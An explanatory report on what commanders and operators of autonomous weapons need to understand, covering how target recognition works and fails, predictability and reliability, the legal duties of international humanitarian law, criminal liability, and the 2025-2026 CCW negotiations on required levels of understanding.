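# What Commanders and Operators Must Understand About Autonomous Weapons

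## What an autonomous weapon does and what there is to understand about it

Once a person has activated it, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets without a human carrying out those steps. Many of those in service are fairly simple. Warships and military bases have air-defence systems with a mode for shooting down incoming missiles, rockets and aircraft, and active protection systems do much the same for a single tank. Some loitering munitions (a cross between a missile and a drone, which circles over an area while it searches) can home in on enemy radars that no person has identified for them. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), covered 154 systems with autonomy in some part of targeting. Of these, 49 fit the definition used by the International Committee of the Red Cross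 (ICRC), under which the weapon both selects and attacks targets without human intervention. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), which reports these figures, adds that almost all such weapons worked under real-time human supervision. They attacked objects and not people, mostly for limited periods, and in places such as the open sea where few civilians were at risk. Those restrictions did more than the software to make the weapons manageable.

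The two most important roles are those of the commander and the operator. The commander decides to use the weapon in an attack and sets its limits, such as the area and the hours. The operator activates the weapon, supervises it and deactivates it if necessary. In a small drone team, one person may do both. Neither chooses exactly what the weapon strikes, or when or where, but international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs the conduct of armed conflict, still places its duties on people. They must therefore make their judgements before launch, or in whatever time supervision allows afterwards, using what they know about how the weapon behaves and the place they are sending it.

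### From activation to strike

The commander sets the limits and the operator launches the weapon or switches it on, after which the weapon runs through a cycle of steps without them. A sensor, such as a camera, heat sensor or radio receiver, measures part of the surroundings. Software compares the measurements with a target profile, which is the set of sensor characteristics that the weapon treats as a target. If an object matches closely enough, the software selects it, and if several match, it may also have to rank them. The weapon then engages the selected object by firing its gun or, if it is a munition, by diving. Unless the weapon has destroyed itself or run out of time or ammunition, the sensor keeps measuring and the cycle repeats.

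According to the ICRC, an autonomous weapon triggers its own attack in response to objects or persons it detects, and the user will not know the specific target or the exact time and place. A long delay between launch and impact does not by itself create this uncertainty. A cruise missile may fly for an hour, but it flies to a point that somebody chose, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon chooses a description, and the target depends on what in the surroundings matches it.

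A profile describes only signals, not whether an object belongs to the enemy or whether striking it is worth the harm to people nearby. A false engagement is a strike on something that is not a lawful or intended target. It can happen because the software matched the wrong object, or because the software matched correctly but the profile poorly represented what the commander wanted to hit. For example, a profile for tanks could match a tank on display outside a war museum.

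### Written rules and learned recognition

Autonomy in this sense has little to do with sophistication. The ICRC points out that a weapon with a very simple design can still be highly autonomous in its targeting. In 2019, it found that existing autonomous weapons generally ran on simple software with written rules.

A munition that homes in on radars stores the signature of one or more types of radar, which might consist of a band of radio frequencies and ranges for the length of the pulses and the interval between them. It measures the same quantities in the signals it receives and treats the source as a target only if the values fall within the stored ranges. An engineer wrote these conditions, which would fit on a page, and another engineer can read them, so anyone can work through them to find what would fool the munition. It will pass by a radar that is switched off, because that radar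 emits nothing, and it will match a different radar that transmits within the same ranges, whoever owns it. The operator cannot learn from these conditions what is next to the radar.

Nobody can write a complete set of rules for recognising a tank in a picture from any angle, in rain, or half behind a hedge. SIPRI calls writing rules by hand "handcraft programming" and says it reaches its limit when tasks and surroundings are too complex for a person to model completely. Developers therefore turn to machine learning. They collect a large number of images, label the ones that show tanks, and run a training procedure that adjusts the internal numbers of a neural network (many layers of simple calculations) until its outputs agree with the labels. The finished image recogniser takes in a new picture and returns a class, usually with a score. Nobody specified that tanks have tracks and turrets.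 Training extracted statistical relationships from the examples, and these may or may not involve the tracks and the turret. If most of the tanks in the training images stood on open ground and most of the lorries on tarmac, relying on the ground under the vehicle would help the network match the labels, which is the only standard that training applied.

This is why such a recogniser can fail on cases nobody listed. The radar-homing munition ignores whatever falls outside its written conditions, but an image recogniser of this simple kind has no list of conditions that anyone could read beforehand, and it returns an answer for every picture, including pictures of things that no developer thought to photograph. SIPRI says the difficulty is knowing what the network has learned, and hence how it might react to inputs very different from its training data. The ICRC notes that machines do not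 see as people do and, because they have no grasp of meaning or context, make mistakes that a human never would. Operators would otherwise check for errors, without thinking about it, by imagining what might fool them, but that is a poor guide to what the network might get wrong.

Systems built on written rules and systems that learn differ in degree. Written rules also rest on a simplified model of the world, and SIPRI uses the term "corner case" for a situation that the model left out. After a failure, though, an engineer can usually find the written rule that gave the wrong answer, while a deep neural network may contain no such rule. A learned system can also change after delivery if its developers let it keep learning in the field instead of freezing it when training ends, which makes the weapon in use somewhat different from the one the testers examined.

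Some of this literature is dated. In 2017 SIPRI described machine learning in weapons as experimental. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025), a study of transparency in military AI, found armed forces using AI for surveillance and targeting. It also raised the worry that commercial off-the-shelf tools like those used in Ukraine might not have been adequately tested for defence. Recognisers have also become much more accurate, but better average accuracy does not remove the problem of unlisted cases. Self-driving cars provide a large body of evidence on this from a neighbouring field. In an assessment for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, Cummings (2026) examined their operation in San Francisco and used the new and unexpected kinds of crash that occurred there to build a hazard framework for AI in weapons. This is an argument by analogy, but if anything the comparison seems to understate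 the hazards for weapons, because the cars drove in one city, in peacetime, where hardly anyone was trying to deceive them.

### An example: loitering munitions and tanks

In a hypothetical attack, a commander has reason to think that enemy armour is moving through a stretch of countryside, draws a boundary around the area, and sends in a group of loitering munitions. The munitions circle inside the boundary, and their cameras scan each vehicle once. Recognition software classifies each vehicle as a tank or not a tank. The munitions strike every vehicle classified as a tank and leave the rest alone. Nobody reviews the classifications before the strikes, and there are enough munitions to hit every vehicle classified as a tank.

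This example is deliberately simple. The recogniser can fail to identify a tank, which then drives on, or it can misclassify a bus or tractor as a tank, causing a munition to hit it. At launch the commander knows the boundary, the hour, the number of munitions and the target category, "tank", but not how many vehicles are on the roads or which of them the munitions will strike.

The errors may also occur in clusters. Every munition carries the same recogniser, so if something about the local combine harvesters makes the network more likely to classify them as tanks, every harvester in the area is in danger at once. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes this as a danger that autonomy arguably adds to the ordinary risk of accidents, because one failure could lead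 a weapon to select and engage many wrong targets.

### What the user may fail to know

The commander's ignorance has more than one source, and reducing one part of it does not reduce another. Part of it is not knowing which features of a picture the algorithm's network responds to and how high a score counts as a match. People call such a network a black box because they can see its inputs and outputs, but how it gets from one to the other is obscure. Testing and better engineering can reduce this kind of ignorance.

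Some of what commanders and operators don't know concerns the environment, such as whether there are tractors on the roads tonight or whether families in the next village have started to flee. They would still not know these things even if they fully understood the algorithm. SIPRI's list of what makes surroundings hard to model includes limits on what sensors can observe, clutter, constant change, and an adversary actively trying to defeat the system. For a machine that only has to find its way, open air and deep water are comparatively easy because they hold few obstacles and follow well-understood physics, while a city centre is hard. Reconnaissance helps reduce this kind of ignorance.

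Some of what there is to understand concerns how the weapon and its surroundings interact, which a person can fail to know while knowing a good deal about each. Suppose the developers correctly report that the network relies heavily on a vehicle's outline, and scouts correctly report that farmers in the district cover their machines with tarpaulins. Neither report is alarming on its own, and a person who has read both still can't know whether the network will class a covered harvester as a tank until someone tests it.

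A weapon's tested conditions are the range of terrain, weather, objects and enemy behaviour in which testers measured its performance. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a system and what the system meets in use. The tarpaulins are a small example. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a digest of studies by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), list this among the most common data problems, along with incomplete, low-quality and false data. They add that hidden interactions within a system, or between it and other systems, can produce unintended effects, and that testing cannot necessarily validate a system against everything a complex environment might contain.

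Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, describes the resulting failures as "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". Everyone can know that failures will occur, even though nobody can anticipate when a particular failure will happen or what form it will take. Spazian and colleagues observe that this knowledge may itself be a basis for anticipating harm. The distinction matters because no one could ever be at fault for launching if commanders had no grounds to expect any failure.

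### Predictability, reliability and understanding

Predictability is how far people can foresee the weapon's actions and effects before they use it. Reliability is how consistently the weapon performs as intended under stated conditions. People often treat the two as the same, which does little harm with a rifle. The ICRC distinguishes how often a system fails (reliability) from how it will perform in a particular circumstance (predictability). The reason to separate them is that a failure can itself be predictable, as *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) notes. A recogniser that never works in fog is unreliable there but entirely predictable, so a commander who knows this can wait for the fog to lift. A highly reliable recogniser that fails on rare occasions nobody can characterise is worse, because the commander cannot plan for its failures.

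In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, Holland Michel (2020) examined what it means for an intelligent system to be predictable. The answer depends on what one is trying to predict: performance (whether the system will do its task as well in use as it did in testing), individual actions (such as whether a munition will strike a particular vehicle on a particular road), or outcomes (the effects of using the weapon). The commander of the tank hunters could have good evidence about performance and still be unable to name one vehicle that the munitions will hit. Even someone who could predict every classification would not know who would be walking beside the tank when the munition arrived.

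The ICRC draws a slightly different distinction, between predictability in a narrow sense (knowing the process by which the system carries out its task) and in a broad sense (knowing the outcome that will result). Every autonomous weapon is somewhat unpredictable in the broad sense, because its surroundings trigger it. Machine learning adds unpredictability in the narrow sense. The radar-homing munition is therefore unpredictable mainly in the broad sense, and the tank hunters in both. The distinction is useful in practice because a commander can make outcomes more predictable without changing the software, by using the weapon in a smaller area, for a shorter time or in an emptier place.

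Unlike weight, none of these is a fixed property of the hardware. Spazian and colleagues, drawing on the 2020 study, say that predictability and understandability are neither static nor universally measurable, and depend on the user's capacity to understand the system and on the character of the environment. A manufacturer who certifies a weapon as "predictable" therefore gives little information without specifying the environment and the user.

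Functional understanding means knowing what the weapon will do, when it will fail and what the consequences will be, without necessarily knowing its code. Drivers understand their brakes this way. They know that a car needs more distance to stop on a wet road, though most could not draw the hydraulic circuit.

Explainability is the extent to which anyone can give the reasons for a particular output of the system in terms a person can use, such as why it classified a harvester as a tank. Research on explainable AI, which Wood (2024) notes extends to military systems, tries to supply such reasons. One method fits a simpler model, short enough to read, to the outputs of the black box. Marijan points out that the result approximates what the network does, and she cites scholars who call much of what this research offers an "ersatz understanding". Whether commanders need such explanations is disputed.

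Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This human weakness can cancel the benefit of everything above. If the tank hunters had an operator who could stop a strike, the operator would add little by simply trusting the word "tank" on the screen. Spazian and colleagues warn that even redundant systems, which designers add to reduce risk, may worsen this bias and so undermine the operator's oversight.

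### Informed decisions

The demand that launch decisions be informed has been part of the debate since the mid-2010s. It developed around the phrase "meaningful human control", which Horowitz and Scharre trace to a 2013 report by Article 36, a non-governmental organisation. They describe three components of such control: operators make "informed, conscious decisions" about the use of weapons; they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure they act lawfully; and the weapon's design and testing, together with operator training, make effective control possible. CNAS (2015) presented the same list to states at the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons that April.

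A year later, Roff and Moyes (2016) argued in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without clarity or awareness of what is going on, is not exercising control in any substantive sense. They wanted users to understand the outcome they seek, the technology, and the context in which it will function. They also noted that the predictability of outcomes depends on understanding or controlling that context, and therefore concluded that designers must supply a weapon with guidance and constraints on where people may use it.

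Horowitz and Scharre hold that a fighter pilot has meaningful control when firing at an aircraft beyond visual range, with seconds to decide and only sensors and processors to go on. If they are right, meaningful control doesn't require seeing the target with one's own eyes. It doesn't require certainty either, since every weapon sometimes misses. But the pilot has a particular aircraft in mind, while the commander of the tank hunters has only a description of the targets and a boundary. The commander needs something in place of a particular target, and the obvious candidate is knowledge of what that description will match inside that boundary.

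*Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024), the text of a talk, objects that requirements such as predictability are open to interpretation, and that concentrating on predictability is unlikely to reduce awful outcomes. The objection is partly right, since a perfectly predictable weapon will hit civilians if its commander means it to. This shows that predictability is insufficient, but not that it is unimportant. If the requirement is vague, that is a reason to define it more precisely.

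For the decision to launch to be a judgement about this attack and not a gamble, the commander needs grounds for thinking that the recogniser's trials resembled this countryside on this night. The commander also needs some idea of what else is on the roads and what will happen to it if the recogniser is wrong. The weapon's general record is not enough on its own. A roulette player knows the odds exactly and is still gambling, and a commander who knows only that the recogniser did well in trials is worse off than the player, because the trials may have been unlike this attack.

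## What the law of armed conflict requires an attacker to know

No treaty in force specifies how well a commander must understand an autonomous weapon. Lawyers have to derive the requirement from older rules that do not mention software but depend on what an attacker can expect to happen.

Most of these rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate attacks, Article 57 lists the precautions an attacker must take, and Article 36 obliges states to review new weapons. According to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified it by June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey did not sign. Several of these countries make drones and loitering munitions, so the other rules that bind them matter.

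States outside the Protocol are bound mostly by customary law, which consists of rules that states generally follow because they accept them as law. The ICRC's casebook notes that the rules on the conduct of hostilities exist in both the Protocol and custom, and that the customary versions also cover civil wars. The bans on indiscriminate weapons and attacks, the proportionality rule and the duties of precaution all have customary counterparts. *Algorithmic fog of war* (Kwik and Van Engers, 2021) reports disagreement over whether states outside the Protocol must carry out the formal weapon reviews that Article 36 requires. It adds that skipping the review does not make an unlawful weapon lawful, so every state has a reason to examine the weapons it buys.

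### Aiming an attack and limiting its effects

Article 51(4) covers three kinds of attack: those not directed at a specific military objective, those using a weapon or method that cannot be directed at one, and those using a weapon or method whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage at the time.

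Some weapons fail this test wherever they are used. Kwik and Van Engers give the example of the M-87 Orkan, a rocket system from the Yugoslav wars, which the war crimes tribunal in The Hague regarded as indiscriminate because it could not be directed at specific targets in Zagreb. More often, the weapon can be used lawfully, and the question is whether a particular attack is lawful.

A commander who launches the tank-hunting munitions has not chosen a particular tank, so it is not obvious what counts as the attack or when it begins. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper first published in October 2025, takes the view that each engagement is an attack and that it begins when a person activates the weapon, though it acknowledges that lawyers differ on this. It takes this view because people must make the legal assessments, and activation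 is the last moment when they are sure to have the chance. On this view, the commander must satisfy the law at launch for every strike the munitions might make, anywhere inside the boundary and for as long as they are circling.

An attacker does not have to be certain what a weapon will do, since any weapon may malfunction and requiring certainty would outlaw them all. The ICRC limits the duty to reasonably foreseeable changes in circumstances, and Kwik and Van Engers point out that the law has never demanded perfect accuracy. But the commander must still be able to foresee what kinds of object in the area could match the target profile. In the ICRC's view, activating a weapon against troop carriers is an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it, or if the commander does not know whether anything besides enemy vehicles could trigger a strike and,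 if so, what.

On this reading, attacking in ignorance is a breach even if the munitions happen to hit only tanks. People would judge an artillery crew the same way if it shelled a map square without finding out what was in it. The crew would have broken the rule even if the square turned out to hold only an enemy battery.

The commander must also foresee whether whatever matches the target profile will still be a lawful target when the munition arrives. A tank is a military objective by nature and will normally remain one throughout the flight. A civilian lorry that soldiers have borrowed to reach the front is a military objective only while they are using it, and its outline on camera does not show whether they are. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. It also wants a ban on using them against people, whose status can change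 within seconds if they surrender or are wounded. States have not agreed to either limit, and the ICRC presents both as new rules, though it grounds them in existing law. Under current law, a commander needs to know much more about the area to use a lorry profile than to use a tank profile.

### Precautions before and during the attack

Article 57(2) places its main duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who must do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military. In an ordinary attack, somebody looks at the target, or at a picture or report of it. The commander of the tank hunters can only verify a description in advance. To do that, the commander must find out which civilian objects in the area resemble a tank to the sensor, not only to a human observer, at that time of day and in that weather.

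Attackers must also choose the means of attack that will avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, so far as that is feasible. To compare their options, they need some knowledge of the alternatives as well as of the weapon they plan to use. The ICRC argues that an attacker may have to give up an autonomous weapon if another available weapon would allow a person to intervene before the strike. It also rejects the excuse that a weapon was too fast for precautions, because the attacker chose to use it.

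The third duty, proportionality, is to refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. This requires a forecast. Suppose trials show that the recogniser mistakes one civilian vehicle in a hundred for a tank, and that this rate holds in the area of the attack. The commander should then expect 0.2 mistaken strikes if there are 20 civilian vehicles on the roads, and three if there are 300. Strictly, proportionality concerns harm incidental to a strike on a lawful target, so some lawyers might deal with mistaken strikes under the duty to verify instead. The commander needs the estimate either way, and it depends on both the weapon's error rate and the amount of civilian traffic. To judge proportionality, the commander also needs some idea of who is likely to be near the real tanks.

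The military advantage is also hard to estimate. Several states, including Germany, France and the United Kingdom, hold that an attacker should assess it for the attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this if the strikes belong together, as when loitering munitions destroy several radars of one air-defence system, but otherwise wants each strike to be proportionate on its own. A column of tanks heading for one bridge might count as a single objective, but tanks parked in separate villages for unrelated reasons probably would not, so the commander could not use the value of destroying one to justify the harm done around another.

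Finally, Article 57(2)(b) requires the attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. To meet this duty, the attacker needs information during the attack. The operator must know what a developing failure looks like on the screen, how long a stop command takes to reach the munitions, and what they will do if they lose the radio link. If nobody can watch the attack, nothing can become apparent and the duty has no practical effect. The ICRC therefore argues that designers must make timely intervention possible or fit the weapon with an effective means of destroying or neutralising itself.

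Some military lawyers instead read Article 57 as requiring an analysis, but not requiring a human to carry out every part of it. They say a machine might one day do the verifying and weighing as well as a person or better. Even if they are right, the people who decide on the attack would still need grounds for believing that the machine does the analysis properly in the place being attacked.

### The weapons review

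Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers do this before anyone has planned an attack, so they have to foresee how the weapon will perform in its normal or expected use. The ICRC concludes that the weapon must be understandable, predictable and explainable enough for them to do so. If the weapon's functioning later changes in a way that affects how it selects or engages targets, the state must review it again. A munition that keeps learning in the field could therefore need a new review within days.

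Kwik and Van Engers explain that, after reviewing a weapon, a state can accept it conditionally, with instructions on when and how to use it. For commanders, these conditions are the most useful product of the review. A rule such as "do not use where civilians operate tracked vehicles" turns a finding about a neural network into a condition that a commander can check with a scout or a drone. The commander must know the conditions and be able to tell whether the attack meets them.

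### The reasonable commander

All these rules depend on expectations, so a court needs to decide whose expectations count. The usual standard comes from the judgment of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) in *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003). Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo from September 1992 to August 1994 and was tried for a campaign of sniping and shelling against the city's civilians. To assess proportionality, the judges imagined a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position who made sensible use of what there was to know, and asked whether that person could have foreseen excessive harm to civilians.

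The proportionality test protects commanders from being judged in hindsight. The ICTY's case summary, *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), notes that the test concerns expected harm and anticipated advantage, whatever the actual results. This can also count against an attacker, as in one of the shelling incidents, where half of the victims were soldiers but the judges still found the attack disproportionate because of what its planners had clearly expected.

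The test is what a reasonably well-informed commander would have known in the real commander's circumstances, with the information available. Commanders are excused for not knowing something only if they could not have found it out. The ICRC adds that attackers must do everything feasible to obtain the information they need for a meaningful assessment, so they cannot rely only on what has already reached them.

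Suppose a test report on the tank hunters warns that nobody tried the recogniser on combine harvesters. A commander who never received the report, and had no reason to suspect a problem, has a fair excuse. If the report was lying unread on the commander's desk, the information was available, and the attack can be unlawful even though the commander honestly expected no harm to farmers. A commander who read the warning, knew the harvest was under way and launched anyway is in an even worse legal position.

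Whether the commander read the warning affects criminal guilt. The Galić judges adopted an explanation of "wilfully", in the Protocol's provision on attacks against civilians, that includes recklessness but excludes ordinary negligence. A person is reckless if they are not certain of a result but accept that it may happen. The commander who read the warning arguably accepted that possibility, while the one who left it unread looks merely negligent, unless they did so to avoid finding out.

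The judgment is not entirely clear on this point. It requires the prosecution to show that the perpetrator "was aware or should have been aware" of the victims' civilian status, and the second phrase sounds like negligence. The ICTY's summary has only "was aware". A prosecutor would prefer the judgment's wording, but the judgment excludes negligence a few lines earlier, so that wording is an unsafe basis for convicting somebody who was just badly informed.

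A commander's awareness of their own ignorance can turn a mistake into a crime, because a commander who knows that nobody has tested the weapon against something on the roads knows that there is a risk. But nothing in the Galić reasoning treats ignorance as grounds for a heavier sentence.

### Where a poorly informed user may escape

The International Criminal Court sets a stricter standard. Under Article 30 of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, a person is normally guilty only if they acted with intent and knowledge. A person knows of a consequence if they are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events, and intends it if they have that awareness or mean to cause it. Being aware only that a consequence may occur is much weaker than this. The Case Matrix Network, which publishes guides to the elements of international crimes, says in its discussion of attacks on protected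 buildings that recklessness may be insufficient under the Statute.

If the recogniser mistakes one civilian vehicle in a hundred for a tank, and its errors are independent of each other, the chance that it will mistake at least one of 300 civilian vehicles is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. A commander who knows the error rate and the number of vehicles comes close to knowing that a civilian vehicle will be hit. Even this commander might be acquitted, because the crime of attacking civilians requires intentionally directing an attack against them, and the crime of disproportionate attack requires knowing that the harm will be clearly excessive. A commander who never asked for the error rate would be even harder to convict, because that commander would not know how likely such a hit was.

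Kwik and Van Engers regard this as a serious defect because opacity could shield users and designers from liability by keeping them ignorant. A user who knew nothing about how the weapon behaved would not meet even the more lenient standard of *dolus eventualis*, which requires only that a person be aware of a risk and accept it. Kwik and Van Engers cite the American case of Michael Coscia, who was convicted of manipulating financial markets with a program that placed false orders. The court relied heavily on testimony that he had asked for a program that did this. If he had asked only for maximum profit and the program had learned to place false orders by itself, intent would have been much harder to prove. Causation raises a similar difficulty, because courts usually ask whether a reasonable person could have foreseen the result, and an unexplained failure gives them little evidence for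 an answer.

Command responsibility does not close the gap when no person has committed a crime. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is responsible for crimes committed by forces under their effective command and control if they knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that the forces were committing or about to commit them. The commander must also have failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures in response, and the crimes must result from a failure to control the forces properly. "Should have known" covers careless ignorance, but only of crimes, which only people can commit. If a munition misclassifies a harvester and the operator who launched it had no criminal intent, there is no crime for which the commander could be responsible under Article 28. The article would cover a commander who ignored signs that crews were deliberately sending munitions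 into villages.

A user who launches a weapon they barely understand and kills people they did not expect to be in danger may well have broken the rules on precautions. The state may be responsible for the breach, and the armed forces can discipline the user, but an international conviction is unlikely. This gives commanders an incentive not to study a weapon's failures, because a prosecutor would need to prove that they knew about them. Armed forces can weaken this incentive by recording who received which warnings, which makes it harder for commanders to claim they did not know.

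### Whether opacity can itself break the law

Kwik and Van Engers argue that the problem extends beyond individual guilt. Armed forces most want automation in complex, changing surroundings, which pushes them towards machine learning and therefore towards opaque systems. But the law assumes foresight at every stage. Before adopting a weapon, a state must be able to establish that the weapon can distinguish military from civilian objects. Before an attack, the commander must be able to estimate its effects. After something goes wrong, the state must find the cause, prevent a repetition and punish anyone responsible. A fully opaque weapon obstructs all of these tasks, so a state that uses one may be unable to meet its obligations.

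They say that no rule explicitly prohibits opaque AI, but that "an argument could be made" that a state cannot use a fully opaque weapon while complying fully with the law. They also accept that opacity comes in degrees, and that commanders in the field need only a reasonable understanding of how the weapon will work in the situation at hand. Understanding how its inputs affect its behaviour would probably be enough.

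Before an attack, the law requires foresight, which does not always depend on explanation. People predicted the tides from tables long before anyone could explain why tides occur. If thorough trials show what the recogniser does with every sort of vehicle in the district, the commander can forecast the results without knowing how the network reaches them. Opacity is unlawful at this stage only if it prevents the forecast. After an attack, explanation matters more because investigators want to know why the munition hit the harvester. Opacity makes compliance harder at this stage, but not impossible. As Kwik and Van Engers note, a user who cannot correct the cause of an error can still prevent a repetition by withdrawing the weapon.

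The ICRC holds that using a weapon whose output the user cannot understand, predict or explain is "tantamount to blind firing", and it would count such a weapon as indiscriminate by nature. It is particularly concerned about weapons that go on learning after activation and about complex swarms, whose behaviour people could describe only in probabilities. The concern about learning is persuasive because the weapon changes after it has been tested, but the objection to probabilities seems too broad. Gunners also rely on probabilities to plan where artillery shells will land, and they can do so lawfully because they have measured the scatter and know how far it extends. The same would be true of a swarm if testers could measure its behaviour equally well, although perhaps nobody can.

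The ICRC's views are influential but do not bind states, and the ICRC acknowledges that states disagree about what the existing rules require of autonomous weapons. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports a draft text from the current negotiations that would prohibit using an autonomous weapon when the user cannot anticipate and limit its effects. That wording is narrower than a demand for explanation and easier to derive from Article 51(4).

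### The comparison with ordinary missiles

The main objection to this is that it invents a duty, since no rule mentions understanding an algorithm. Soldiers lawfully fire guided missiles every day although few of them could explain how the seeker processes its signal, and nobody calls this blind firing. They rely on their state, which has tested, reviewed and issued the missile. On this view, soldiers should be able to rely on their state in the same way when they use a loitering munition.

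William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, supports part of this objection in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), which sets out ten questions about AI systems whose outputs nobody can explain. He writes that commanders are entitled to assume that the weapons issued to them comply with the law, subject to any limits in the review or in the instructions for use. This is sensible, because most lieutenants would do the legal review badly, and an army could not function if every one of them had to repeat it.

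The comparison with missiles supports the objection less than it first appears to, and the ICRC uses it to make the opposite point. A soldier who fires a laser-guided munition need not know the optics, but must know that it follows a laser, because smoke can block the beam. If the munition relies on satellite navigation, it matters whether the enemy is transmitting false signals. Users of ordinary missiles therefore already need a functional understanding of guidance. They have also usually chosen the target. If the seeker fails, the missile misses something that a person had judged to be lawful, whereas if the tank hunters' recogniser fails, they can select something that no person has judged.

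Reviewers cannot foresee the circumstances of each attack, which is an objection to the argument from review. By Boothby's own account, they normally consider the intended circumstances of use and need not consider others. They may have approved the tank hunters for open countryside in summer without knowing that farmers in one district cover their machines with tarpaulins. Only somebody planning the attack can discover that, and Article 57 requires the planners to find out.

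This reply refutes the claim that the state's knowledge can replace the commander's, but it does not show that the commander must understand the algorithm. If the review produced a complete list of the conditions in which the recogniser fails, the commander would need to know only that list and the countryside, and would not need to understand the network. For a radar-homing munition with a page of written rules, the list might be nearly complete, and in that case the objection largely succeeds.

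Boothby says that testers must list every factor that can make an AI system perform badly, and must test for all of them. This may be impossible for learned recognisers. Kwik and Van Engers quote the computer scientists Doshi-Velez and Kim, who say that nobody can list every scenario in which a system may fail at a complex task. If they are right, a commander who relies on the weapon's review will sometimes be relying on a list with unknown gaps.

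Boothby asks whether good test results are enough when nobody knows how the system reached them. The system may have given the right answers for the wrong reasons, and the same reasoning may later produce a disastrous error. He leaves the question open, and expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and to set thresholds for different uses. Under the current rules, test results do seem to be enough when the commander has good grounds for thinking that the attack resembles the tests, because flawed reasoning that gave right answers in the tests should mostly keep giving them in similar conditions. The less the attack resembles the tests, the less the results support the expectations that Articles 51 and 57 require, and the state's approval cannot compensate for that.

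Boothby also asks whether it matters that people make mistakes too. It does, because a weapon that errs less often than the soldiers it replaces could spare civilians, and banning it for being opaque would then lead to more deaths. He answers that people can usually identify, understand and promptly learn from human errors, which may not be possible with an AI system. That is a reason for caution with weapons that nobody can investigate, but it does not settle the matter if the difference in error rates is large and well established in the conditions of the attack.

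The commander of the tank hunters can therefore rely on the review for the failures it lists, but must check that list against conditions in the district. Neither the review nor the commander's own study of the weapon offers much protection against unlisted failures. The commander can still limit what such a failure could hit by confining the weapon to roads with no civilian traffic, or by waiting until the traffic has gone.

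## What states have agreed and what armed forces require of their own personnel

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and incendiaries. In 2023 its members instructed a Group of Governmental Experts to draw up "elements of an instrument", meaning building blocks for a possible agreement. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, chaired the Group and rewrote a draft between rounds of talks. The Group works by consensus, so a few delegations can remove wording that nearly everyone else wants, and they removed much of the wording on how well people must understand these weapons.

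Many of the positions below come from the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a series of transcripts that speech-recognition software generated. The UN does not treat them as official records, and some delegates spoke through interpreters. The transcripts show well enough what each delegation wanted, but they are too unreliable to settle questions about exact wording.

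### The draft of December 2025

An earlier draft had called for weapons whose effects were predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to their users. None of these words appears in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of 18 December. (GGE stands for the Group, and LAWS for lethal autonomous weapon systems.)

The draft kept much of the substance. It would prohibit using an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. States should ensure that those responsible for using the weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, for instance by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. They should also ensure that the weapon's capabilities and limitations, and its anticipated effects in different circumstances, "are understood". The means listed were testing,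 including realistic simulations, and guidance, training and instructions for operators and the chain of command. A separate part on accountability added understandable interfaces, and training in what the autonomous functions can and cannot do in the circumstances where personnel expect to use them.

For the commander of the tank hunters, this would cover most of what the rules on attack already require. But the phrase "are understood" does not specify who must understand. A state could claim to comply if its test engineers understood the recogniser thoroughly and the commander had only attended a briefing. Testing, training and interfaces were also only things that states "should" provide. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) records the complaint that these were recommendations and not obligations.

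### The argument over four terms

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, argued in March 2026 that an adequate understanding of a weapon's effects depends on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, and asked the Group to put the terms back. In den Bosch put them back in the draft report, which he circulated on 7 July, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The terms were in paragraph 39(c), which became 40(c) in the changes he suggested in August. He acknowledged that some delegations found them problematic, but said others considered them a crucial condition for using such weapons lawfully.

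Pakistan made the fullest case for including the terms predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The draft elsewhere required people to determine from a weapon's anticipated effects whether using it would comply with IHL. Pakistan argued that they can do this only if they can anticipate the weapon's behaviour (predictability), and that their judgement means little unless the weapon behaves that way consistently (reliability). The draft also required individual accountability and effective investigations, and investigators cannot establish what happened unless the developers have built in traceability and explainability. On this view, the paragraphs on human control and those on accountability both depended on the four terms.

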